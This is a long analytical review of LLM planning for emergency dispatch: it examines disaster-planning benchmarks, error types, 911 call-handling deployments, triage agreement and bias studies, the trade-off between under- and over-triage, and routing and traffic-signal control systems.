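Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with tree of thoughts had the best score, solving 171 of 233 tasks (73.39%). The same model solved 169 with chain of thought, which needs one call to the model instead of roughly 24. Each method was run only once, so a difference of two tasks is too small to show that tree of thoughts is better.

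Across all models and methods, 8,523 of 16,310 plans failed, or about 52%. The table shows how the first errors were distributed.

| Method (figures are % of its failures) | Tool mismatch | Parameter binding | Surplus steps at the end | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 50.4 | 34.6 | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Chain of thought | 54.6 | 31.7 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| Tree of thoughts | 52.3 | 31.0 | 15.6 | 1.1 |
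| Monte Carlo search | 32.2 | 50.1 | 6.6 | 11.1 |
| ReAct | 58.2 | 28.7 | 11.3 | 1.6 |

Almost none of the failures come from output in the wrong format. The extra steps that the paper calls hallucinated use real tools that the task didn't need. Monte Carlo search stands out because it often chose a suitable first tool but gave it the wrong inputs, or ended the plan too soon. Chen and colleagues suggest that weaker models can't judge a half-finished plan, so the search relies on inaccurate scores. About a third of the early stops came from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

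Weak models also dominate the pooled figures. Ministral-3B contributed 953 failures and Gemini 335. In Gemini's best run, 34 of the 62 failures began with a tool mismatch, 26 with a parameter error and two with a surplus step. For a dispatch service that can afford a strong model, parameter errors therefore make up a larger share of failures than the table shows, and surplus steps a smaller share.

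ReAct had the best average score (54.29%, against 44.91% for direct prompting), but some of the gain probably came from the worked examples in its prompt. It had four, including the chain from rainfall forecast to converter to flood model, while the chain-of-thought prompt had two and the direct prompt had none. ReAct helped small models most. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 45.92% to 65.67%, the same as GPT-5.4's best score.

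Other work supports planning in smaller pieces, though. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) found that a chain of prompts beat a single prompt by 26 to 37 points on tasks for household service robots, and that small local models gained a lot.

### The right tools with the wrong inputs

A planner can choose every tool correctly and still write a plan that doesn't match the reference plan. Gemini's best run had the right tools in the right order in 82.40% of tasks, nine points above its exact-match score. Chen and colleagues call this the semantic-execution gap. The gap averaged between 6.7 and 9.0 points, depending on the method. The largest gap was 22 points, for Llama 3.3 70B, which chose the right tools in 60.94% of tasks but wrote only 38.63% of the plans correctly.

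Stronger models seem to be better at parameter binding, which means giving each tool the right inputs. Among plans with the right tools, Gemini got the inputs wrong in about one in nine and Ministral-3B in about one in three. The researchers conclude that the gap depends more on the method than on the strength of the model, because the average gap is about the same for Gemini (9.3 points) as for Ministral-3B (9.7). But Ministral-3B chose the right tools far less often, so it had fewer chances to get the inputs wrong.

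Tool mismatch is the most common first error, but a second disaster benchmark suggests that fixing the choice of tools would correct fewer than half of the faulty plans. *Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced DORA, which has 515 tasks from 45 real disasters and 108 tools. The models must run the tools and produce an answer, such as the area of a landslide near a reservoir or the shortest undamaged road to a hospital. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 53.74%. The experts' own sequence of tool calls scored only 80.48%, because the tools that interpret the images make mistakes.

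The researchers then told three models which tools to use and in what order, leaving them to fill in the inputs. Gemini 3.0 Flash followed the experts' sequence much more closely, but its score rose only to 55.71%. The other two gained 1.08 and 4.40 points. Many runs gave a tool the wrong earlier result, such as the wrong map layer to measure, and specifying the right tools doesn't fix that error. Because a first error can hide a second one, the shares in the table above, which show where plans first diverge, don't show how many plans a given repair would correct.

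### When reasoning spoils the output

In DisasterBench, 12 of the 14 models did better when prompted to reason before answering (chain of thought) than when prompted directly. But with chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 57.94% to 36.05%, and the number of its plans whose first error was a parameter error rose from 32 to 114. Chen and colleagues attribute this to "instruction clash", in which the instruction to reason freely conflicts with the instruction to write a plan in a strict format.

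Their follow-up test supports this. When they switched on JSON mode, which forces the model to output valid JSON, the score recovered to 62.23%. They tried this only with DeepSeek-V3.2, and JSON mode often confines the whole answer to JSON, so it may have removed the free reasoning along with the clash.

Judging by the published counts, the cause may be more trivial, with the model numbering its steps from one instead of zero. With chain of thought, 96 of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans had the right tools and step numbers, and 84 of those were entirely correct. So at most 12 of the 114 plans with a parameter error can have passed the tool check. The other 102 or more failed both checks, as they would if the numbering was off by one. Wrong tools later in the plans could also explain these failures, but then it's hard to see why a formatting switch would fix so many of them. If the numbering was at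 fault, a person could have followed most of these plans easily, though a controller might well have rejected them.

Requiring a fixed response format can make some models' plans worse. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) compared plans for groups of robots with and without a required response schema. With the schema, the score of one 9-billion-parameter model fell from 87.3% to 19.1%, and a Gemini model's score fell from 89.5% to 80.9%. But a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 70.0% to 77.7%, and that of the largest model tested rose slightly, from 93.2% to 95.0%. Anyone building a dispatch planner would have to test the exact combination of model, prompt and format, and retest after changing any of them.

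### Do errors simply multiply?

People often explain the failure of long plans by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. If each step is independently right with probability p, a plan of n steps is right with probability pⁿ. A planner that gets 98% of steps right would get 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of four-step plans right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was nearly perfect on single-step tasks in DisasterBench. If errors at each step were independent, it would have scored about 92% on four-step tasks, but it scored roughly 53 to 61%, depending on the method. Independent errors would produce those scores only if the model succeeded at just 85 to 88% of steps, and it would then have failed at least one single-step task in ten, which is more than it actually failed.

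Longer plans must therefore make each step harder in some way. The links between steps may be one reason. A single-step plan takes all its inputs from the user, but a four-step chain has three links, and the planner can get each of them wrong. If steps succeed 98% of the time and links 85% of the time, the chance of a correct plan is 0.98⁴ × 0.85³, or about 57%, which fits the results. That doesn't prove the explanation, since almost any falling curve with a second adjustable number would fit them too. The planner also has to guess how many steps the reference contains, and a longer task leaves more room for a plan that works but differs from the reference.

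Robot navigation shows the same pattern. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026), one planner scored 100% on single-step tasks and 65.57% on multi-step tasks, while another scored 97.06% and 80.33%. Estimating multi-step success by multiplying single-step scores would have ranked the two planners in the wrong order.

In DORA, the gap between the best models and the experts' tool sequence grew from 7% on tasks with two or three steps to 56% on tasks with eleven or more. But Wang and colleagues conclude that the variety of tools matters more than the number of calls. Models did comparatively well on long tasks that follow a flood or fire through several dates and repeat the same steps for each. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 67% of the experts' score on these, compared with 76% on short damage-assessment tasks and 48% on reports that combine many different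 tools.

Longer plans do fail more often, but the usual way to estimate how often, multiplying the success rates of single commands, is unreliable. In these tests it erred on the dangerous side by predicting too few failures. A dispatch service that relied on it would expect 92% of plans to succeed when only 57% might. Testing whole plans as long and varied as a real incident requires would be better.

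### What a match with the reference can show

DisasterBench compares each plan with one reference plan, without running it. The experts checked that every description fitted its workflow, but some tasks may still have more than one good solution. For example, the benchmark's list of connections allows a foggy photograph to go either straight to the tool that detects objects in fog or through an image restorer first. If the reference takes one route and the model takes the other, the model gets no credit. The prompt for direct planning included an instruction to use as few tools as possible, which settles some of these cases, but a model that followed this instruction would lose credit wherever the reference takes the longer route.

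In the DORA results, Gemini 3.0 Flash's tool calls matched only the first 35.55% of the experts' sequence on average, so at most about 36% of its runs can have followed the whole sequence. Its answers still scored 53.74%, so a good part of that credit must have come from runs that took another route. Wang and colleagues treat the answer as the main measure for this reason.

Valid plans can also fail when they are carried out. In *GuideFetch* (2026), the tasks are guiding a person with a robot dog and fetching an object, either in sequence or in parallel. All 180 plans from a Qwen3.5 model matched the reference, but only about 80% of the simulated runs succeeded. In *One Ocean, Many Tasks* (2026), a benchmark for marine robots, 95.0% of the plans from Llama 2 7B were valid, but the model completed only a third of its missions. ChatGLM3-6B wrote valid plans 36.7% of the time but completed 55.6%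 of its missions, partly because a conventional program took over when a plan was invalid. These two models are old and had only nine missions each, so the exact rates mean little, but the results suggest that a competent fallback can matter more than a valid plan.

DisasterBench also doesn't let the planner revise its plan in response to results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) shows that planning while acting can, in principle, do at least as well as planning everything in advance. Feedback helped in DORA, where Gemma-4-31B scored 51.17% when it received each result before choosing the next step and 44.26% when it planned without them. The highest score, 54.41%, came from writing a plan first and then carrying it out with feedback. Some of the plans that failed in DisasterBench might therefore have succeeded if the planner could have corrected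 them during execution, for example after the flood model rejected the unconverted forecast.

*GeoDisaster* (2026), another disaster benchmark, scores the tool sequence separately from task success, which should help distinguish these cases. It uses GPT-5.5 as the judge for all its measures, so its results depend on how well that model judges plans.

The DisasterBench scores are from the spring of 2026, and newer models may do better. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from robot tasks. In *RobotWorld* (2026), OpenAI's Astra completed 16 of 84 simulated and varied tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13, with one attempt at each. Those tasks also require a model to interpret what a robot observes and to control the robot, so a model that scores low on them could still score much higher on written workflows.

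## Emergency calls and dispatch: what tests and deployments show

Emergency services already use AI, but mostly for work that comes before any planning. *Survey* (Carey, December 2026) reported that 42% of 911 centres, which answer emergency calls in North America, are using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 emergency-communications professionals surveyed would start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. They broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. The 42% includes centres that are only looking at products, so it doesn't show how many callers AI affects.

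Staff shortages are probably one reason for the interest in using AI for dispatch. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 774 US centres in which one in four dispatch positions was vacant between 2019 and 2022. Centres can use AI for very different jobs, only some of which involve a plan.

| Task | What the AI produces | Does it involve a plan? |
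|---|---|---|
| Transcription and translation | The caller's words as text | No, but later plans start from this text |
| Non-emergency calls | An answer, a referral to a form or a transfer to a person | Usually one step, which may amount to sending nobody |
| Priority advice | A code, or a ranking of calls | No, it covers how urgent a call is but not who goes |
| Sending units | Named vehicles with destinations, in some order | Yes |

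None of the deployments described here lets a language model send units. Only one of the tests includes that step, and it is a simulation.

### Two systems that answer calls

In New Orleans, AI answers some 911 calls. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (August 2026), the tool can answer only when all human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It then works out whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give the caller information or updates. Otherwise, it passes the call to a person.

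The Orleans Parish Communication District, the city's 911 agency, has used this tool from Carbyne for about two years. The agency explained the conditions after the Shreveport Times reported in a headline that AI would answer 911 calls "instead of a human", though the newspaper noted in the article that the tool would not replace dispatchers.

Deciding that two callers mean the same crash is a comparison rather than a plan, but it can have the same effect as deciding to send nobody else. The 200-metre limit keeps most calls away from the tool, but a call from within the limit could still be about a second crash, which can easily happen in the traffic queued behind the first. A caller may also have news about the known crash, for example that a car is now on fire. The agency says it has safeguards so callers can reach a person when they need one. To judge the tool, though, we would need to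 know how often it mistakes a new emergency for an old one, and we can't learn that from the fact that it has been in use for two years.

Craighead County in Arkansas uses an AI agent, nicknamed "Lezle", on its non-emergency line. *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, by Taylor, summarises a report on the agent by the local station K8 News. In almost two months, the agent had taken close to 5,000 calls and handled over half of them without a dispatcher. Many were questions about records or warrants. Over the latest 30 days, it had cut the dispatchers' non-emergency call load by 56%.

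Dispatcher Terra Summers recalled that, early on, the agent told some callers reporting car crashes, "Please go online to file this accident report". This was a serious error because the county sends an officer to every car accident. Dispatchers report such errors to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer. Taylor doesn't report how many callers were told to go online or whether any of them came to harm.

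A reader can find the error only by comparing the reply with the county's policy. The reply is clear and polite, and it would be correct in a place where the police take reports of minor crashes online. If the county has an online reporting form, the reply refers to a real form that the caller can use, so it is neither a hallucinated action nor an execution mismatch.

Comparison with the caller's words might not find it either, because a person who reports a crash may never ask for an officer. For dispatch, the definition of semantic drift therefore has to include the agency's standing rules as part of the request. Dispatchers know these rules but callers usually don't, so someone has to write them down for the software.

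The reply was also a latent failure. The call ended normally and no software reported a fault, but no officer set out. The call may have counted as a success because the agent handled it without a dispatcher. A measure such as the 56% rises with every call that the agent keeps from a dispatcher, including calls that a dispatcher should have handled.

The agent transfers callers at once if they use trigger words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". Someone who says "a truck just hit my car at the lights" uses none of these. Adding "accident" to the list would catch more crashes, but not this one, and it would also transfer people who only want a copy of an old accident report. It would fit the policy better to prevent the agent from ending a call about a new crash until a dispatcher has received it. The software would still have to recognise the crash, but it could no longer refer the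 caller to the web form instead of a dispatcher.

### Errors in the text a plan starts from

Transcription and translation look like the safest tasks on the list because a person still makes every decision. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, examined a service that translates text messages from 55 languages for a 911 centre in Ohio. They visited in September 2025 with an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker, who brought phrases based on real messages.

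The system was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the Nepali tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The number of supported languages, 55, is therefore a poor measure of how many people can use the service.

This case study covered two languages and reported no accuracy scores or error rate. The centre had no error rate either, because its software supplier had provided no evaluation data and no human translator checked the translations, even afterwards. The dispatcher sees the original message beside the translation but usually can't read the original, and the sender doesn't see the translation.

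If a message says "my father can't get out" but the translation says "my father got out", a planner could write a faultless plan for the wrong situation. Every check that compares the plan with the request would miss the error, because it would also use the translated text.

Court and colleagues also object to comparing machine translation with no language help. The city already provides human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. Staff at the centre prefer voice calls because they can hear distress and background noise. A fair test would compare the translator with an interpreter on the phone, though some people who text can't safely speak.

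### What agreement with experts can establish

Tests of priority advice usually compare a model's answers with those of professionals. *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage* (Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues, 2024) divided 392 real ambulance requests from a large US city into 98 groups of four. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, picked which patient in each group should come first. A panel of experienced critical care paramedics voted on the same groups.

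The model agreed with the panel on 75 of the 98 groups (76.5%), while random picks would have agreed on about a quarter. It matched 45 of the 48 groups on which the paramedics were unanimous (93.8%), which leaves 30 matches among the other 50 (60%).

The result for unanimous groups suggests that even a small model without special training can recognise the clearest cases. The 60% is harder to interpret because at least one paramedic also disagreed with the panel's choice in each of those groups, so the model was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed. The reference was also the panel's vote rather than what happened to the patients, so the model and the paramedics could agree and both be wrong, for example if a request left out an important symptom.

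Choosing one patient from four also leaves out much of a dispatcher's job. A dispatcher with three free ambulances needs to know whether the other patients can wait, and for how long. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and rated this study as raising high concerns about both its method and its applicability.

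Human dispatchers are an imperfect standard too. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about events in progress and 83% of calls about events no longer in progress. A model that copied those dispatchers exactly would repeat their errors. A good score for one model also doesn't mean another will do as well. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that studies of LLMs in emergency triage report agreement with human raters ranging from a kappa of 0.125, barely better than chance, to 0.899.

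*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations between one LLM agent playing the caller and another playing the dispatcher. The dispatcher had to sort each call into one of 32 types of complaint and follow the matching protocol. The researchers created 100 synthetic calls from 50 hospital records by giving each case two kinds of caller, such as a relative or a bystander. Four physicians judged that the dispatcher agent contacted the right other services in 94% of cases, told the caller to call back if necessary in 97% and gave advice in 91%.

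The 94% score is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring how units are sent. But in the 2025 preprint by Li and colleagues, LLMs also generated the replies from outside services such as the police and fire brigade, so the score measures whether the agent chose a suitable kind of service, not whether that service had a vehicle to send. The physicians also differed significantly from one another on this measure, and the panel included no professional dispatchers. The reported response time of 1.8 seconds in life-critical cases comes from a simulated timeline based on the number of utterances, so it does not measure real delays.

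Guey and colleagues used a test that needs no expert answers. They had 11 models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assign police priorities to invented 911 calls. The five-level scale runs from OMEGA (no officer needed) through ALPHA, BRAVO and DELTA (officers needed immediately) to ECHO (an immediate danger that requires specialists). Each of 15 scenarios had two versions that differed only in one detail about a person's religion, gender or race. Each model rated every version 30 times in each of two languages, for a total of 19,800 answers.

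In calls about violence in progress, the detail made almost no difference, with an average shift of 0.015 levels. In ambiguous calls, such as one about a man loitering near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

The direction of the shift depended on the scenario. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag by an average of 0.385 levels but lowered the priority of the monument call by 0.233. In Mandarin, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the monument call by two full levels, the same gap as between an immediate response (DELTA) and a routine follow-up (ALPHA). Guey and colleagues conclude that agencies should test candidate models on scenarios from their own area. Much of such a test should consist of ambiguous calls, since obvious emergencies alone would not have revealed the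 problem.

A model can have a low bias score and still assign the wrong priority. The researchers describe an office hostage-taking with casualties as an ECHO call, but report that all 11 models rated it DELTA. If ECHO was right, every model rated the call one level too low, though their bias scores for that scenario were close to zero.

### Sending too little and sending too much

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors are under-triage or over-triage. Under-triage gives a call too low a priority and usually harms the caller, because help may arrive too late. Over-triage gives a call too high a priority, which ties up a crew and can harm another person who needs it, even one who has not called yet.

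Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, show how to weigh the two. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, m the cost of missing an emergency and u the cost of an unnecessary referral. Withholding care costs p × m on average, and referring the patient costs (1 − p) × u. Referral is therefore the better choice whenever

p > u / (u + m).

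If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, patients should be referred when their chance of needing emergency care is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33%. A patient with a 20% chance should be referred in the first case but not in the second, although the medical assessment is the same.

The researchers applied this to 576 written patient cases, 64 of which physicians had judged to be emergencies. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI, had caught about 48% of the emergencies and referred about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily. The newer study tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. All of them except GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and referred 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily when given no instructions about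 costs.

Those percentages correspond to about 33 missed emergencies and 51 unnecessary referrals for ChatGPT Health. A model at the worse end of both ranges would miss 4 emergencies and make 143 unnecessary referrals. If both errors count equally, ChatGPT Health does better, with a total of 84 against 147. If a missed emergency counts ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, it does worse, with 381 against 183. The order changes when a missed emergency counts about three times as much, so which system is better depends on the weight given to each error.

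All the models were good at ranking patients by risk, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to unstated priorities rather than poor medical knowledge. When they put a cost ratio of five or ten into the prompt, GPT-5-mini's share of correctly routed emergencies rose by roughly 50% without an increase in unnecessary referrals. But the smallest models hardly responded to such instructions when they ran without reasoning, and Anthropic's models adjusted in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified.

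These were written cases about patients seeking advice, but the same trade-off appears in emergency call centres. Lee and colleagues report one comparison in which a model classified 60.8% of calls correctly and call-centre specialists 47.6%. The model over-triaged fewer calls than the specialists (31.1% against 45.7%) but under-triaged more (8.1% against 6.7%). Per 1,000 calls, using the model instead of the specialists would mean 146 fewer cases of over-triage and 14 more of under-triage. If one case of under-triage does more than about ten times the harm of one case of over-triage, the specialists did better despite their lower accuracy.

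A model that detects more emergencies may not improve the service. Lee and colleagues found only two randomised trials, both of older machine-learning systems rather than LLMs. In one, software that monitored calls for cardiac arrests detected 85.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for usual dispatch, but raised more than four false alarms for every real arrest. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1% of arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other trial, staff deciding which patient to prioritise when ambulances were short chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with software and 62.5% without it, but Lee and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high.

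For dispatch, the cost ratio can't stay fixed either. Sending an ambulance to a minor injury does little harm when ten are free, but when only one is left, it could leave the next cardiac arrest patient without help. A ratio in the prompt that suits a quiet morning may therefore be wrong by the evening, and the planner would need to know how many ambulances are free to apply the right one.

### A correct code with no ambulance behind it

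Suppose a town has three ambulances, and someone at Mill Lane calls at 14:00 about a man with crushing chest pain. A language model gives the call the highest medical priority, as would any panel of paramedics.

| Ambulance | Status on the dispatch board | Actual status | Time to Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free | Has a flat battery | 4 minutes if it could start |
| 2 | On its way to a sprained ankle | On its way to a sprained ankle | 7 minutes |
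| 3 | Free | Free | 16 minutes |

The planner turns the code into send(ambulance 1, Mill Lane) because ambulance 1 is the nearest free vehicle on the board. A validator that reads the board accepts this step, and nobody notices that it doesn't match the real situation until the crew reports the flat battery at 14:03.

Ambulance 3 could now reach Mill Lane at 14:19. Ambulance 2 has spent three minutes driving the other way and is now ten minutes from the patient, so it could arrive at 14:13. If the board had been correct, the planner could have diverted Ambulance 2 at 14:00, and it would have arrived at 14:07. The stale entry delayed the ambulance by six minutes, even though the priority code was right from the start.

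Diverting ambulance 2 also requires that ambulance 3 take over the sprained ankle, that someone tell that caller about the delay, and that the agency's rules allow a crew to leave a call it has already accepted. The two priority codes determine only which patient comes first. If an earlier over-triage sent ambulance 2 to the ankle, that error has now delayed help for the man at Mill Lane.

A test like that of Shekhar and colleagues would give the model full marks for putting the chest pain ahead of the ankle. In a simulation like *DispatchMAS*, an LLM playing the ambulance service could simply have replied that ambulance 1 was on its way.

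## Routing, traffic signals and drones: how much of the plan the model writes

A language model can write out every movement of an ambulance, or only a few numbers that other software uses to plan those movements. Giving more of the work to conventional software removes some kinds of error, but semantic drift can occur however the work is divided.

| What the model writes | Example | What this removes | What remains |
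|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement | Each turn from the ambulance station to the school | Nothing | All three failures |
| A choice among fixed actions | Which approach to a junction gets the next green light | Hallucinated actions, if software rejects anything off the list | Drift and execution mismatch |
| Parameters for a conventional controller | How much traffic a blocked lane can carry | Invented movements, and mismatches with any limit the controller enforces | Invented values, drift, and mismatch when the situation changes |
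| The problem for a route solver | Start, destination and closed roads | Invented roads, if the map comes from elsewhere, and routes that break a stated rule | Drift in the translation, and mismatch wherever the map is wrong |

### Writing the route or writing the problem

English, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *NSP*, compared a model that writes the route itself with one that leaves the search to an algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received a written description of a house with 5 to 25 rooms and a trip to plan. In some runs it answered with a list of rooms, and in others it wrote a program containing a map of the house and a search method, which a computer then ran. If the program crashed or took longer than a minute, the model received the error message and tried again, up to five times. The table gives the percentage of routes that reached the destination.

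| Rooms | Route written directly | Route written after reasoning in words | Program that finds the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 93 | 98 |
| 15 | 48 | 73 | 99 |
| 25 | 17 | 74 | 100 |

In the 25-room houses, 97% of the program's successful routes were the shortest possible, compared with 0 to 2% of those the model wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini was small even for 2024, and current models would probably do much better at writing routes directly. But a standard algorithm finds the shortest route every time, so there is little reason to have any model search for one.

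These results are less informative about closures. Some trips came with forbidden rooms or passages, but the paper defines success as reaching the destination, and a valid path as one whose rooms and connections all exist. Neither definition requires a route to avoid the forbidden rooms or passages. In the paper's worked example, none of them connects to the rest of the house, so the right answer is the same with or without the ban. The system also treats any route as "verified and correct" if the program ran without an error.

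### A closed road

Suppose the flood dispatcher types, "Get an ambulance to the school, keep off River Road, Mill Bridge is closed." There are three routes to the school.

| Route | Driving time | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| River Road | 6 minutes | No, the dispatcher forbids it |
| Mill Bridge | 9 minutes | No, the bridge is closed |
| Ring road | 14 minutes | Yes |

The solver looks for the fastest route that avoids every closure the model lists. If the model lists both River Road and Mill Bridge, the solver returns the ring road, which takes 14 minutes. If the model leaves out the bridge, the solver returns the route over Mill Bridge, which would be the fastest at 9 minutes if the bridge were open. The ambulance reaches the bridge after 5 minutes, drives back for 5 and then takes the ring road, so it arrives after 24 minutes instead of 14.

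Omitting a road closure can never make the solver's reported time longer, because more routes are then available. The faulty plan therefore tends to look better than the correct one, and a dispatcher who sees only "9 minutes, optimal" has no reason to question it.

The same route over Mill Bridge could result from any of the three failures. The failure is drift if the dispatcher mentioned the closure and the model dropped it. It is execution mismatch if the bridge closed after the last map update. It is a hallucinated place if the model wrote the map itself and Mill Bridge does not exist.

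The point at which the program checks for closures matters too. In the worked example from English and colleagues, the model's program found the shortest route first and then checked it for forbidden passages. For the ambulance, a program like that would find River Road, reject it and stop without checking the ring road. Removing the closed roads before the search avoids this.

The app in *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) collects fire perimeters, evacuation areas, accidents and road closures from data feeds, so less information depends on a model's translation. It passes this data to OpenRouteService, a conventional route solver. The solver guarantees that the route avoids every area and point it receives, but the route may still cross a closure that is missing from the feeds. If there is no safe route, the app sends the user an alert and emergency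 instructions. The areas to avoid include evacuation areas. Taken literally, this would leave no permitted route for somebody who lives inside one, so the software would need an exception for the start of the trip.

### When there are several vehicles and stops

Rescue work often requires a solver to decide which vehicle visits which place and in what order. This is the vehicle routing problem. Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 60 related studies in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*. In one common arrangement, the LLM turns a plain-language description into variables, constraints and an objective, and a conventional solver finds the best plan. The reviewers note that people translating by hand can reverse a constraint or mistake the meaning of a variable. An LLM can make the same errors. If it turned "at least thirteen people at Hill Street" into "at most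 thirteen", the solver's optimal plan would leave both boats at the dock.

A model can also pick the wrong version of the problem. In the classical version, exactly one vehicle visits each place, and the number of vehicles leaving a place must be at least ⌈q/Q⌉, where q is the number of people waiting and Q is the number of seats per vehicle. For the school, this is ⌈9/6⌉ = 2. One visit can't satisfy a minimum of two, so the solver finds no valid plan, even though two trips would collect everyone. The split-delivery version allows several visits to the same place.

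The translation therefore needs to be tested separately from the quality of the route. *Constraint-Aware Route Recommendation from Natural Language via Hierarchical LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a set of 100 requests, each with a reference list of the required places, the constraints on the path, and special conditions such as time or weather. Comparing the model's translation with such a list would show if the model had left out a bridge closure, even if the route looked sensible. But GPT-4o both wrote the requests and interpreted them, so they may be easier for it to interpret than a dispatcher's hurried sentence.

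### Choosing the next green light

A traffic signal has only a few possible actions, called phases, each of which gives a green light to certain movements through the junction. In *ReasonLight* (2026), a controller trained by trial and error proposes the next phase, and a model that interprets camera images may replace it with another available phase. The images show emergency vehicles, which the controller's own data do not identify. With the model, emergency vehicles' average waiting time fell from 13.22 to 1.50 seconds in a Hong Kong scenario and from 12.27 to 2.53 seconds in a French one.

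*VLMLight* (2025) uses a model to decide when a junction needs slower reasoning. In ordinary traffic, a fast trained controller picks the signal phases. If an ambulance appears, the model can hand the decision to a reasoning module. This reduced emergency vehicles' waiting time by up to 65% compared with trained controllers alone, while ordinary traffic did less than 1% worse. In the French scenario, emergency vehicles also waited less under *VLMLight* than under *ReasonLight*, but *ReasonLight* better balanced their needs with those of other traffic.

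A fixed list of signal phases prevents the model from inventing one but, as with *SIGMA*, a well-formed answer can still give priority to the wrong road. The right phase may also come too late, when the ambulance is already stuck behind a queue.

### The virtual traffic police

In the "virtual traffic police" system by Wei and colleagues, the model stays further from the lights and only adjusts a conventional controller's parameters. One of the two controllers they tested, called max-pressure, picks the phase p with the largest value of

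Σ cᵢⱼwᵢⱼ,

where the sum covers the movements that have green in that phase. For a movement from lane i to lane j, wᵢⱼ is the difference between the queues before and after the junction, and cᵢⱼ is a weight for how much traffic the lane can carry.

Suppose an accident blocks the western lane, where 30 cars are waiting, while 18 wait in the northern lane. With both weights at 1, the controller gives the green light to the west, where no car can move. If the model sets the western weight to 0, the north gets the green light. A weight of 0.5 also works at first, because 0.5 × 30 is 15, which is less than 18, but the blocked lane gets the green light again once more than 36 cars are waiting there. In an example from the paper, the model assigned blocked lanes a weight of 0.5 when it had no records of past incidents, and 0 when it had them.

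The model receives the layout of the junction with details of its controller, a description of the incident, records of similar incidents, and instructions for reasoning step by step. The records are meant to keep its output consistent. Software retrieves past incidents with similar descriptions, then others that had similar effects on traffic, since a crash and roadworks can both close a lane.

A second LLM call checks whether the stated effect on traffic makes sense, whether each parameter changed in the right direction and by enough, and whether the changes apply to the right lanes. A setting passes only if it meets all three conditions. The second call runs at a temperature of 0 for more consistent output, while the first runs at 1 for variety.

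The checker's verdict goes into the database to guide later decisions, but the published algorithm has no step that stops a rejected setting from reaching the controller. The lane check also relies on the model's account of which lanes the incident affects, so it could miss the error if the model confuses east with west. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work. The controller has four phases to choose from, and each green light lasts between 15 and 45 seconds, so a bad setting can waste green time but can't create a new combination of green lights.

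The experiments used DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both since superseded, and simulated an hour of morning traffic at a single junction. In heavy traffic after a car accident, the full system cut the average delay by 24% with the max-pressure controller, from 305.5 to 232.3 seconds. With the other controller, which predicts traffic a short way ahead, it cut the delay by 14%, from 215.9 to 185.3 seconds. The reductions for roadworks were smaller, about 4% and 10% respectively.

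The database held three records of accidents and three of roadworks, but none of ambulances or slow pedestrians. These are the results for those two unfamiliar incidents, in heavy traffic with the max-pressure controller:

| Measure and model | No LLM | LLM without reasoning steps or records | Full system, first encounter | Full system, second encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6 s | 65.1 s | 5.2 s | 0 s |
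| Ambulance delay, GPT-4o | 97.6 s | 71.5 s | 71.0 s | 6.3 s |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 4.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time, GPT-4o | 29.7% | 16.2% | 98.0% | 98.7% |

The delay of zero comes from one model's second attempt at the same incident, when the database already contained its first attempt and the checker's comments. The first attempt is the more useful measure for an emergency service, and on that attempt ambulances still waited 71 seconds with GPT-4o. A badly chosen parameter can also be worse than using no model. In the pedestrian results, DeepSeek-V3 without the reasoning steps and records reduced the share of elderly people who crossed in time from about 30% to 4%.

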